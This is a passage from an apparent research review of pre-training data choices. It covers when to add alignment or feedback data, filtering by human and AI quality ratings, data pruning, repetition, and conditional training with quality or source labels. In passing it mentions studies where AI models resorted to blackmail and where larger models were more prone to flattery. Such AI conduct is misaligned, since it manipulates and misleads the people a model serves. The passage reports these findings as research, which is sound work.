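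The researchers checked two of the formula's predictions, and both were close to what happened. From runs with up to 5% specialised text, it predicted that a 10% mix would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. From runs of up to 120 billion tokens, it predicted that a 2% mix would overtake a 5% mix at around 280 billion. Nobody has published anything similar for the effect of human feedback on behaviour, which would mean predicting something like the rate of risky choices.

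### Before and after further training

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) help explain why studies of timing can reach opposite conclusions in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages: general pre-training, post-training on a target (music or following instructions) and further fine-tuning on something else, such as chemistry.

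In one set of runs on music, every model read the target text once, but the share read in pre-training rather than post-training varied. Immediately after post-training, the model that had read all of the text in that stage did best. After the chemistry fine-tuning, models that had read some of the music in pre-training remembered it better, and splitting the text between the two stages worked best. In other runs, every model could repeat the target text in post-training until it stopped improving. Early exposure then made almost no difference to the immediate result but still reduced forgetting, a benefit that an experiment ending at post-training would have missed.

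The researchers explain this with a very simple network, in which the strength of each feature is a product of two weights, u·v. Training changes u in proportion to v, and v in proportion to u. If both are zero, neither can change, so post-training can't start a feature that pre-training left at zero. The network then has to learn the new task by altering features it shares with other tasks, and later training overwrites them. If a fraction α of the pre-training text comes from the target task, a feature with strength β in that task has an effective strength of αβ, so a small α can be enough to start it if β is large. Weights in real language models are rarely exactly zero, so for them the explanation describes only a tendency.

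The effect of timing also depends on how much specialised text is in the mix. Liu and colleagues started midtraining on code at different points between 12 and 105 billion tokens into pre-training, and found that a mix with a high share of code helped if it began early and did harm if it began late. A study that compares early and late insertion at only one concentration may therefore favour whichever timing suits that concentration.

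### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out what each team compared.

| Study | Material | Later training | What the test measured | Timing that did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AI behaving well | General fine-tuning and DPO | Choices in similar situations | Start and end nearly equal |
| Sam and colleagues | Rephrased pages, refusals, harm tags | Safety fine-tuning, then mathematics | Compliance with harmful requests | After 20–60%, or from the start when steering by the tag |
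| Minder and colleagues | First-person reflections | Conversations in the same voice | Constitution and unseen dilemmas | From the start |
| Minder and colleagues | The same | The same | Jailbreaks | The end was enough |
| Feng and colleagues | Music | Chemistry | Memory of the music | Split between the stages |
| Baek and colleagues | Chemistry, music, proofs | The same text | Prediction of that text | Early for 300 million tokens of music, late for 30 million |

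Some of the disagreement comes from when the researchers measured the effect. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents added at the end had by far the larger effect on the base model. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout was ahead, as Feng and colleagues would predict, but only slightly. The effect mostly persisted when Tice and colleagues continued training on harmless material, though a longer or more disruptive stage might reveal a clearer difference between the two models.

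The tests also differ in how closely they resemble the training. Late insertion did well on jailbreaks, which the fine-tuning examples practised directly, and on Tice and colleagues' questions, many of which matched the documents. Early insertion did notably better on dilemmas that nothing had prepared the models for. But late insertion can also carry over to new situations. Tice and colleagues' late documents helped on textbook questions that none of the documents covered, and Anthropic's late documents and stories reduced blackmail without describing it. Minder and colleagues' late model may have failed on the dilemmas because of something particular to reflections. For example, a final stage of short comments on unrelated web pages may teach a model to comment more than to choose.

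Persona binding is another possible explanation. Minder and colleagues trained every model on conversations in the persona's voice, and the advantage of starting early on the dilemmas depended on those conversations. Tice and colleagues' post-training wasn't connected to their documents in this way, so if starting early helps mainly by giving later examples more to build on, their experiment would have missed most of the difference. OpenAI's reasoning training had no matching examples either, which may be one reason its documents had no clear effect on agentic tests. Repeating Tice and colleagues' comparison of early and late documents, with post-training that matches the documents, would test this directly.

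For a developer choosing now, the end of pre-training is the sensible place to start adding feedback. Doing so takes little compute, works against jailbreaks and in the situations the documents describe, and can be added to a finished run. The evidence for starting at the first token comes mostly from one experiment with small models, though it matched its early and late material more carefully than the other experiments that tested values.

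### Other evidence on model size

*Beyond Safe Data* uses safety verdicts that are shorter and more frequent than Minder and colleagues' reflections, with one about every 100 words throughout pre-training and fine-tuning. The paper compares this with using verdicts only in fine-tuning, on models of 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. At every size, the models with verdicts from the start were harder to attack. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way also recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the version that had verdicts only in fine-tuning.

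But the late version's ability to recognise unsafe text improved quickly with size and began to catch up. The researchers suggest that, for larger models, annotating only a later part of the corpus might keep much of the benefit at a lower cost, but they haven't tested this. The persona results showed the opposite trend, with the early advantage growing. Both could be right, because larger models may learn to recognise harmful text from a few examples, while fine-tuning gives a model little practice in weighing one value against another.

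In NVIDIA's 2023 experiment with toxicity labels, the benefit did not shrink as models grew to 8.3 billion parameters, but the researchers did not compare labels introduced early in training with those introduced later.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* varies the amount of material more systematically than any of these. Its researchers trained three models, with 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters, on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of alignment documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. This design can show how the effect of late documents depends on their amount and on model size, but not whether the same documents would have had a larger effect at the start, because all three models had already finished most of their pre-training.

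*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) confirms that alignment has no equivalent of the scaling laws that predict loss, and that findings on scale conflict. Larger models have been more prone to flattery and easier to corrupt with poisoned data, for instance. The paper proposes measuring the effort a method needs to keep one risk at a fixed level, and fitting a separate exponent for each risk as models become more capable. Its simulation uses invented parameters and does not claim to describe real training, but the measure would suit experiments on when feedback should start. Researchers could count how many post-training examples models of several sizes need to reach the same rate of risky choices, with and without early feedback. If early feedback reduced that number by a larger proportion at each larger size, its benefit would be growing with scale.

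## Whether filtering text by human judgement improves scaling

Developers have used people's opinions to choose pre-training text since at least 2019, to make models more capable rather than better behaved. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). The votes were a readily available sign that someone had found a page worth reading. GPT-3 needed far more text than those links could supply, so OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise text like those pages, Wikipedia and books, and used it to pick similar pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

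Korbak and colleagues used filtering to reduce unwanted output. But the efficiency claim depends on whether a model learns more from each token of filtered text, and whether that advantage grows as training runs get larger.

### What better text is worth

In the Chinchilla scaling law, limited data adds B/D^b to the loss, and a filter that makes every token more informative lowers B. If it cuts B by 10%, the data multiplier is

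k = (1/0.9)^(1/b)

With b = 0.28, the value Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, k is about 1.46. A modest cut in B lowers loss as much as almost 50% more data would, because loss falls so slowly as data grows. If b were 0.37, the same cut would be equivalent to only 1.33 times the data. For a model of the same size, the saving in computation is equally large.

The table compares this constant multiplier with one that grows with the amount of data. The growing multiplier comes from a hypothetical filter that makes no difference at 1 billion tokens but raises b from 0.28 to 0.30.

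| Training tokens | Multiplier from a 10% cut in B | Multiplier from raising b to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| 100 billion | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| 1 trillion | 1.46 | 1.64 |
| 15 trillion | 1.46 | 1.99 |

A developer who tested both filters on up to 100 billion tokens would pick the wrong one for a large run. The figures in both columns also depend on an unlimited supply of filtered text, which no real filter provides.

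### A direct test of human ratings

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a testbed for comparing training corpora. It has a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and a fixed training recipe for each model size, so that differences between models come from the data. Its main measure, CORE, averages accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

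In a test of whether people can recognise useful training text, 16 AI graduate students and professors rated 499 documents as good or bad for training a language model. The documents had already passed simple rules against spam and duplicates. The raters had a list of the tasks the model would face, and their instructions also told them to look out for personal information and vulgar language. Their examples included a recipe for noodles with mushrooms, marked good, and a page of dial-in numbers for a prayer line, marked bad. Three people rated each document, and the majority decided its label. On average the raters agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 281 documents.

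The researchers then checked how well several automatic filters matched these ratings. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 50%. For each filter, they also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on roughly the 15% of text that the filter scored highest.

AskLLM, a filter that prompts a language model to judge whether a document would be helpful for training, agreed with human raters most often, about 82% of the time. But the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on CORE, while several filters built with fastText, a simple word-based classifier, produced models that scored above 31. The fastText filters that produced the best and worst models both matched the raters about 73% of the time. Across all the filters, agreement with the raters did not predict model quality.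 Disagreement between the raters can't explain this, because the pattern was much the same on documents where all three agreed.

Li, Fang and colleagues concluded that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful documents, and they suspect that people would choose text with too little variety. Their test doesn't fully support that conclusion. They did not train a model on text that people had picked, since 499 documents are far too few. ROC-AUC measures agreement across a filter's whole ranking, but only the top 15% becomes training text, so two filters with the same ROC-AUC could select quite different documents. AskLLM also improved slightly on the 27.5 that the same pool scored with no quality filter. The result is best read as a warning against choosing between filters by how well they agree with people.

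### Links, votes and explanations

The same experiments also tested the indirect signals that OpenAI had relied on. One filter used PageRank, which ranks a page by the links pointing to it, another sign that people found the page worthwhile. Keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank gave a CORE score of 26.1, worse than using no quality filter.

In a larger test, Li, Fang and colleagues trained fastText classifiers on different sets of good text and kept the 10% of documents that most resembled each set. The language models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 138 billion tokens. The last column is the average over all 53 tasks in the testbed.

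| Examples of good text | CORE | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written instructions and answers, plus popular Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 21.4 |
| A mix like GPT-3's (Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages, books) | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 34.7 | 18.7 |
| No quality filter (RefinedWeb, a public corpus) | 36.9 | 19.8 |

RefinedWeb's preparation differed slightly from that of the other corpora, so small differences from the last row mean little. Even so, text resembling pages that Reddit users had linked to gave no sign of being better than ordinary cleaned web text.

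The best filter still depended partly on votes, because its examples included high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain difficult subjects simply. But the kind of text probably mattered more than the votes, since both sources of the filter's examples consist mainly of questions or requests followed by helpful answers, and many of the test tasks take that form.

Adding sources that most people would call good could also make a model worse. When a third of the training text came from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code, CORE rose by 2.2 points if the web text came from C4 but fell by 1.2 points if it came from the best filter.

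### Filters built on AI ratings

If people's ratings are too few to filter a corpus, an AI system can supply more ratings. QuRating, a 2024 method from researchers at Princeton, had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on writing style, required expertise, factual content and educational value. The researchers trained a smaller model on these comparisons, much as developers train a reward model, and used it to score a corpus. Selecting for educational value worked best. The resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model did about as well as one trained for 50% more steps on randomly chosen text, a data multiplier of about 1.5. The researchers had to sample documents in proportion to their scores, because taking only the highest-rated ones left too little variety.

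FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, comes from a similar process. Llama 3 70B scored web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value according to written criteria, and a small classifier learned to reproduce the scores. Many developers have since adopted such classifiers. But *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score enough to pass the filter, so the classifier partly measures tone.

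In *DataComp-LM*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 on CORE, while one trained on half as many tokens from the researchers' own filtered corpus scored 44.1. The corpora differ in more than their filters, but if the filters explain most of the gap, a model would need more than twice as many tokens chosen for educational value to match one trained on text chosen for its resemblance to helpful answers.

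*Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a later study of German-language models, found evidence to the contrary. It compared filters based on written definitions of educational quality and information value with one that selects text resembling instruction data. The filters based on written definitions produced better models, and those models kept their lead after supervised fine-tuning. The advantage of instruction-like text may therefore not hold in every language or on every test, and a carefully written human standard can still be competitive.

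### Why good reading can be poor training text

A rater sees one document at a time, but a document's value for training depends on what else is in the corpus. The thousandth clear introduction to photosynthesis adds almost nothing, while a badly written forum post about a rare engine fault may be the only one of its kind. People also notice polish, but a model can learn facts and vocabulary from clumsy prose.

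A document's value also depends on what the model is for. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from Apple, describes BETR, a filter that selects documents by their similarity to benchmark questions rather than by a general idea of quality. It takes more than 14,000 questions from the training portions of ten benchmarks and ranks a sample of 10 million web documents by similarity to each question. A document's score is its best rank across all the questions. A fastText classifier then extends the scores to the whole corpus.

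The researchers also used BETR to select text resembling well-known sources, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the results. Average accuracy on the ten benchmarks was 56.0% without a target, 55.9% with text resembling Wikipedia, and 52.6% with text resembling scientific papers. Few human readers would have guessed that text resembling a collection of computer-generated school mathematics exercises would do better, at 60.4%.

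There seems to be no single body of good text for a reader to recognise, because filters can perform equally well while choosing mostly different documents. A version of BETR that used 39 other benchmarks as its targets performed almost the same overall as DataComp-LM's filter, although only 32% of their selections overlapped.

Human judgement still enters through the benchmarks, which people wrote to test abilities they care about. The researchers fitted scaling laws to more than 500 models and found that BETR needed 4.7 times less computation than the lightly cleaned pool to reach the same accuracy, and 1.8 to 2.5 times less than DataComp-LM's filter, depending on the pool. If benchmark accuracy behaved like loss with b = 0.28, a multiplier of 4.7 would mean a 35% cut in B. By this evidence, people's judgements about which tasks matter are a better basis for filtering than those about which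 pages are good.

Such a filter improves results on the benchmarks it targets but can do worse than other filters on the rest. The version aimed at the ten benchmarks scored 44.2 on the 39 others, while DataComp-LM's filter scored 46.3. The gains also varied among the ten, with computation reduced by factors ranging from 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 10.4 on school science questions.

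### Pruning that beats the power law

All these multipliers could be constants. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether choosing examples well could change the shape of the scaling curve. Under a power law, a model learns less from each new random example than from the last, because more of the example's content is already familiar. If a developer could discard the redundant examples, the model might keep learning something from each one that remained.

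The theory covers a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Examples far from the boundary of a briefly trained probe model count as easy, and those near it count as hard. It is better to keep the easy examples when data is scarce, because they show the general pattern, and the hard ones when data is plentiful, because they add the details.

If the developer always keeps the same fraction of examples, the error falls quickly at first and then returns to a power law with the same exponent as without filtering. To beat the power law, the developer has to keep a smaller fraction as the pool grows. The error can then fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. The errors of image classifiers trained on standard datasets also fell faster than a power law over the range tested.

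The usual practice is to keep a fixed fraction of a corpus, such as the top 10%, which by this theory gives a constant multiplier at best. The exponential gain is also measured only against the number of examples kept. To achieve it, the original pool has to grow faster than the training set, and people or software must score the whole pool.

An imperfect ranking limits the gain further. Sorscher and colleagues measured this imperfection by the angle between the probe's boundary and the correct one. At 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Pruning beyond these limits brings back the power law. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, most of the rankings they tried worked poorly, and even with the best they could discard only about 20% of the images without loss.

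Human approval seems a poor basis for such a ranking, which would have to closely track what the model has yet to learn. People disagree about individual documents, and a fixed rating can't change as the model learns. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based pruning in general performs badly once 30% or less of the data remains, which would rule out the aggressive pruning that a better exponent requires.

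Later work has found more support for multipliers than for better exponents. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam and Chen, 2025) added a quality term, Q, to the Chinchilla formula as a multiplier on data, and tested it by injecting different amounts of noise into training data for translation and text prediction. Loss changed predictably with quality, and the effective amount of data shrank less than proportionally as quality fell. But noise is much easier to measure than human approval, and the formula doesn't give a value of Q for a page that people like.

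Training data can affect the scaling exponent in some settings. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), a particle physics study, cites earlier work in which changing the training distribution altered the exponent of an identical network. Neither paper tested human ratings.

### When the best text runs out

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* using CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They started from 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a widely used filter that keeps the best-matched 10%. When training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million samples, or about 35 passes through the filtered pairs, training on the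 unfiltered pool worked better.

To explain the reversal, Goyal and colleagues let the exponent itself depend on quality and repetition. On the kth pass through a set of examples,

exponent = b · (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)

where b is the exponent for fresh data and τ is the number of passes after which it halves. On ImageNet, b was 0.18 for the best tenth of the pairs and 0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. Better data therefore did have a larger exponent, which is the growing advantage that a filter would need, but repetition wore it away. If τ were 4, for example, the best tenth would have an exponent of 0.09 on its fifth pass, below that of fresh data from the fourth-best tenth. The measured curves crossed at about that point.

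The best filter therefore depended on the length of training. Keeping the top 10% was best up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% from there to about 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

Language models seem to tolerate repeated training text fairly well. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten passes through a strictly filtered corpus could beat one pass through a corpus ten times as large, if they adjusted the training recipe. But the text has to be good enough. In *Repetition over Diversity*, one subset did poorly after 4.8 passes, although other filtered subsets gained from repetition.

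Repetition is only one reason to relax a filter as models grow. The Apple researchers estimated that BETR works best when it keeps the top 3% of text for a training run of 10²⁰ operations, and the top 30% for one of 10²³. The trend appeared even when models read each document only once, which suggests that larger models also benefit from greater variety. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) offers a compatible explanation, which is that classifier-based filters help mainly by removing bad text rather than by finding a small set of excellent documents.

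Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case of this argument by asking which corpus gives the best model when computation doesn't matter. They trained models of many sizes for many passes on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Filtering was clearly better for the smallest models, but among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the raw text overtook those trained on any of the filtered versions after enough training.

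The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text, or about 14 million tokens, so the shortage of text explains part of the result. But the large models also gained from text that looks worthless. Adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model, probably because the shuffled text still shows which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues think only a large enough model can process bad text separately from good text. They expect real harm only from falsehoods that look like good text, such as many pages that call Copenhagen the capital of France.

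The researchers tested every model on the same held-out text, including pages from FineWeb-Edu. In the end, models trained on all the text predicted educational writing better than those trained only on filtered text.

No developer can act on this yet, because the larger the pool, the more training raw text needs to overtake filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. For all 240 trillion tokens in DataComp-LM's pool, Mohri and colleagues project that raw text would overtake text filtered by RefinedWeb's method at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. They extrapolated this from pools at most 1/24,000 that size. They still expect filtering to be important when computation is limited.

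The trend counts against the stronger efficiency claim. Filtering avoids using computation on less useful text, which matters less as computation grows faster than the supply of text. So the data multiplier from a fixed filter should shrink at very large scales, whether the filter's standard comes from people, an AI rater or a benchmark.

Mohri and colleagues did no post-training and didn't test behaviour, so a developer may still have good reason to remove abusive text. But their result means that removal could eventually make a model somewhat less capable, which gives developers a reason to consider keeping low-quality text and labelling it instead.

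## Whether labelling text by quality makes pre-training more efficient

Conditional training avoids the shortage of text that a strict filter creates. A developer can apply it to quality as well as behaviour by marking each document with a rating and asking for the top rating when using the model. The model can then still learn spelling, facts and rare words from low-rated pages.

In the 2023 experiments, conditional training left language benchmark scores about the same, so the labels did little harm but didn't clearly make training more efficient either. Labels could help in two ways. The model might learn more from each document, which is what a data multiplier is supposed to measure. Or it might learn the same amount but produce better output, because users can ask for the best writing in the corpus instead of the average. Testing a model trained with labels without asking for any rating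 helps to separate the two effects.

A rating can't help much simply by making a page easier to predict. For an ideal model,

average loss per document without labels − average loss with labels ≤ log(number of possible labels)

Knowing which of two labels a document has can directly reduce the loss on that document by at most 0.69 nats on average. At a loss of 2.6 nats per token, a page of 1,000 tokens has a total loss of 2,600 nats, so this reduction is negligible. Any large saving has to come from a change in what the model learns from the page, for example if it uses more of its limited capacity for reliable text.

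### Seven ratings for every image

The largest reported savings come from image generation. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2026) trained generators with 360 million parameters on 16 million captioned images, each rated by seven reward models. Three of these (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward) predict what people prefer, and AestheticScore rates visual appeal. The other three judge how well the image fits its caption, whether it shows what the caption describes, and whether it is scientifically correct. *MIRO* sorted each reward model's scores into bins holding equal numbers of images, so a label gives an image's rank rather than its raw score.

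Generators of this kind learn to remove noise. Training mixes an image x with random noise ε to give x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·ε, where t is between 0 and 1, and the network v learns to predict the difference between the noise and the image. Dufour and colleagues gave it the ratings s along with the caption c, and otherwise kept the usual objective:

minimise ‖v(x_t, c, s) − (ε − x)‖²

To generate an image, they request the top rating on all seven scales. They also run the network with the bottom ratings and push the result away from what it predicts. In theory, this produces images in proportion to

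p(x | c, top ratings) · [p(top ratings | x, c) / p(bottom ratings | x, c)]^ω

where ω sets the strength of the push. If an image is six times as likely to get top ratings as bottom ones, setting ω to 2 multiplies its weight by 36. Unlike basic conditional training, this method lets the user make the model stricter without relabelling the data, by raising ω.

The labelled model passed the standard model's final score up to 19 times sooner. The table gives these speed-ups and the scores at the end of training. It also gives results for adding the labels only in the last 10% of training, and for leaving out the one rating that the row measures. GenEval, in the last row, was not one of the ratings. It tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

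| Score | Speed-up | Standard | Labels throughout | Labels for last 10% | Without this rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AestheticScore | 19 | 5.18 | 6.28 | 6.22 | 5.05 |
| HPSv2 | 6.2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| PickScore | 3.5 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| ImageReward | 3.3 | 0.52 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| GenEval | – | 52 | 57 | 56 | – |

### What the speed-ups measure

The researchers measured all four speed-ups on scores that they had given the labelled model as labels and then asked it to maximise. The standard model got no such request and learned to produce images like those in the training set, so its scores should level off near the average for that kind of image however long it trains. A labelled model can pass that level as soon as it has learned roughly what highly rated images look like.

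The 19-fold speed-up is the least convincing figure. Training lasted 500,000 steps, so this speed-up means that the labelled model overtook the standard one after about 26,000. Yet Dufour and colleagues report that between 25,000 and 50,000 steps, both models' images for simple prompts such as "a panda" and "a ladder" were still noisy and incoherent. Apparently a model can get a good aesthetic score while producing images like these. When the researchers left AestheticScore out of the labels, the model ended slightly below the standard one on that score, so the other six ratings did not improve it.

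The gains on the three preference scores are more convincing. A model trained without ImageReward's ratings still achieved about three quarters of the gain on ImageReward, and the results for HPSv2 and PickScore were similar. The test isn't fully independent, since each model still had two other sets of ratings based on human preferences. But the results suggest that the labelled model learned something about what people like and not just the quirks of one reward model.

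GenEval comes closest to measuring ability, and the gain on it was 5 points, mostly from harder prompts. The score for drawing two requested objects rose from 55 to 68, and the score for giving each object the right colour rose from 29 to 38, while the score for drawing a single object fell from 94 to 92.

The aesthetic rating seems to have lowered the model's score on GenEval. A model labelled only with AestheticScore got 33, compared with 52 for the standard model, and removing that rating from the full set of labels raised the labelled model's score from 57 to 63. In a version that also trained on AI-written captions, the score rose from 68 to 75 when the model was asked for a fairly high aesthetic rating instead of the highest one. Human taste doesn't predict well whether a picture shows what the user asked for, much as human raters didn't predict well which web pages would train a good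 language model.

### Late labels and other uses of the ratings

The results for late labels weaken the case for labelling from the start. Dufour and colleagues trained a standard model for 450,000 steps, then used the labels for the last 50,000, keeping total training the same. This model achieved nearly all of the gain on AestheticScore, two thirds of it on ImageReward and 4 of the 5 points on GenEval. If labels mainly made the model learn faster, using them for a tenth of the training should have brought much less. The result better fits the idea that labels teach the model to respond to a request for quality, which it can learn quickly once it can generate images.

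A developer could instead train a standard model and use the reward models afterwards, by generating many images and keeping the one with the highest score. On AestheticScore and HPSv2, a single image from the labelled model beat the standard model's best of 128. The labelled model needed 4 images to match the best of 128 on PickScore and 8 on ImageReward. So the labels save a lot of computation when the model is in use, in addition to any they save in training.

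None of the models the researchers trained for the main experiment went through preference training afterwards, so the experiment lacks the comparison most relevant to RLHF. They compare their method with reinforcement learning mathematically instead. They argue that reinforcement learning narrows the range of images a model produces, whereas a labelled model keeps the full range because it still represents images at every rating. The labelled model as a whole does keep that range, but a user who pushes it strongly towards top ratings also gets a narrower one. The formula for this push resembles the RLHF optimum. Only training models both ways at equal cost could show which method gives better images for the same loss of variety.

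The savings in training steps also don't account for rating the images, which took 369 hours on H100 processors, or 131 without the slowest reward model. One of the paper's headline claims is that its model surpasses FLUX-dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters, using 370 times less training computation. This seems to be an error, because 370 is the ratio between the computation the two models need to generate an image (1,540 trillion operations for FLUX-dev and 4.16 trillion for the paper's model).

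### Marking where a page came from

The closest equivalent for text labels each page with its source instead of a rating. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* introduces a method called MeCo, which puts the page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text for the first 90% of training. The loss covers only the page's text. The last 10% of training uses plain text so that the model also works without the domain.

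A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks with MeCo and 55.7% without it. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens, 1.5 times as many, to reach 56.7%. The test prompts contained no web address, so the gain came from training rather than from the prompt. Adding an invented address that suited each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com, raised the average by another half a point. MeCo helped at every size tested from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three different corpora. The gains seemed larger above a billion parameters, but the trend was noisy and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

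Measured by loss, the usual measure in scaling studies, however, MeCo saved no training data. The model's perplexity on held-out text, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 13.3 with MeCo and 13.2 without it, while the extra 80 billion tokens lowered the standard model's to 12.9. Someone fitting the Chinchilla formula to these runs would conclude that the addresses did nothing. Benchmarks and loss often give slightly different results, but here whether MeCo appears to help at all depends on which one a developer trusts.

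The addresses apparently helped only by marking which pages belonged together. They didn't need to indicate which pages were good, since replacing each domain with a random string again gave an average of 56.7%. Short topic descriptions written by an AI worked about as well, at 56.6%, but writing them took roughly as much computation as training the model.

Marking which pages come from the same source might still help a model identify the good ones itself. In an earlier experiment described in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies mixed with unrelated text, then tested how much the models remembered about the people. Putting a special token before every biography increased the amount the models could memorise. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token helped the models recognise a source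 worth remembering, and that web addresses might do the same. But their corpus had only two sources, both artificial, and real websites are harder to sort into useful and useless ones.

A label can also hurt a model that comes to rely on it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on artificial languages with known rules. Training with labels improved performance on tasks whose prompts were long enough for the model to infer the missing label, and reduced it on tasks with shorter prompts.

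### Ratings on web pages

Two studies from the Swiss university EPFL tested quality ratings on real text. The first, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The quality labels were the corpus's own AI-based ratings of educational value. The researchers labelled 90% of the documents. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt. In the last column, the prompt also included a suitable label, such as the top rating.

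| Label during training | No label in the prompt | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | – |
| Web address | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Educational rating | 46.6 | 47.0 |

The quality ratings did not help the model learn, and prompting it with the top rating added only 0.4 points. Web addresses helped more. A model trained with them matched the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens, though the advantage nearly vanished when the prompts had no worked examples. Adding ratings to the addresses removed the gain. The researchers also tried MeCo's schedule, which ends with unlabelled text, and could not reproduce its benefit. They note that their data, models and evaluation software differed from MeCo's.

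The ratings may have failed because they were too coarse. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that scored 3 or more out of 5, and rounding left just three levels, so the labels separated only good pages from better ones. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with scores to one decimal place. The average rose to 47.3, and after 60 billion tokens the model matched the result of standard training on 100 billion, a multiplier of about 1.7.

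That is the best direct evidence that quality ratings can make language pre-training more efficient, but it is limited. The whole saving corresponds to a gain of 0.6 points on benchmarks, where scores rise so slowly late in training that a small gain equals a lot of data. Fan and colleagues averaged the successful versions over three runs, but the standard model's scores are identical to those in the first study, so the comparison probably depends on a single baseline run.

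Labels describing topic and format in detail also reached 47.3. Five new tokens with no information about the page reached 47.1, a gain two thirds as large as the one from the ratings. The researchers found that the model used these empty tokens to form its own representation of quality. The judgement in the ratings accounts for at most a small part of the improvement.

They also tried putting the label after the page, so that the model had to predict it. The coarse rating had been useless before the text, but it raised the average to 47.1 and saved about 20% of the tokens when placed after it. Here the rating serves as a small extra training task rather than an instruction. This resembles the persona reflections, although those were meant to shape values rather than improve efficiency.

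### Ratings for robots

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people watched two recordings of a robot attempting a task and compared them on qualities they could name themselves, such as speed, carefulness or the formality of a table setting. A reward model learned from these comparisons to score any attempt on any named quality. The robot's controller then learned to reproduce every recorded attempt, good or bad, with that attempt's scores as input. To get good attempts from the controller, the researchers gave it high scores.

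Across four real and two simulated tasks, the method did 38 percentage points better than methods that used only success or failure, or a single overall preference. It could also combine qualities that had not appeared together. In one simulated task, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg and slowly on the right, and the aim was to place it quickly on the right. This suggests that separate labels may ease the stitching problem.

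Torne and colleagues contrast their method with π*0.6, a 2025 system from the company Physical Intelligence. They say π*0.6 estimates how well an attempt is going from whether past attempts succeeded and how long they took, then labels each action by whether it did better than expected. This is the advantage used in advantage-weighted regression, reduced to two labels.

These results concern how best to use feedback on a task, not whether labels save data in pre-training. Torne and colleagues' method can also run in rounds, in which the robot makes new attempts, people compare them, and training starts again with the new labels. A developer could similarly label a language model's own writing instead of other people's text, which would make the feedback on-policy.

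### From images to language

The image results probably carry over to language for controlling output, but less well for speeding up learning. People judge a picture largely by how it looks, so a reward model that scores appearance measures much of what the user wants. Most language benchmarks test whether answers are correct, and asking a model for top-rated text can't supply a fact it never learned.

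Conditional training on text would also look like a huge speed-up if it were judged the way the image model was. Korbak and colleagues' labelled model ended with a far lower toxicity score than the standard model, so it presumably passed the standard model's final score early in training. That would not show that it had learned English several times faster.

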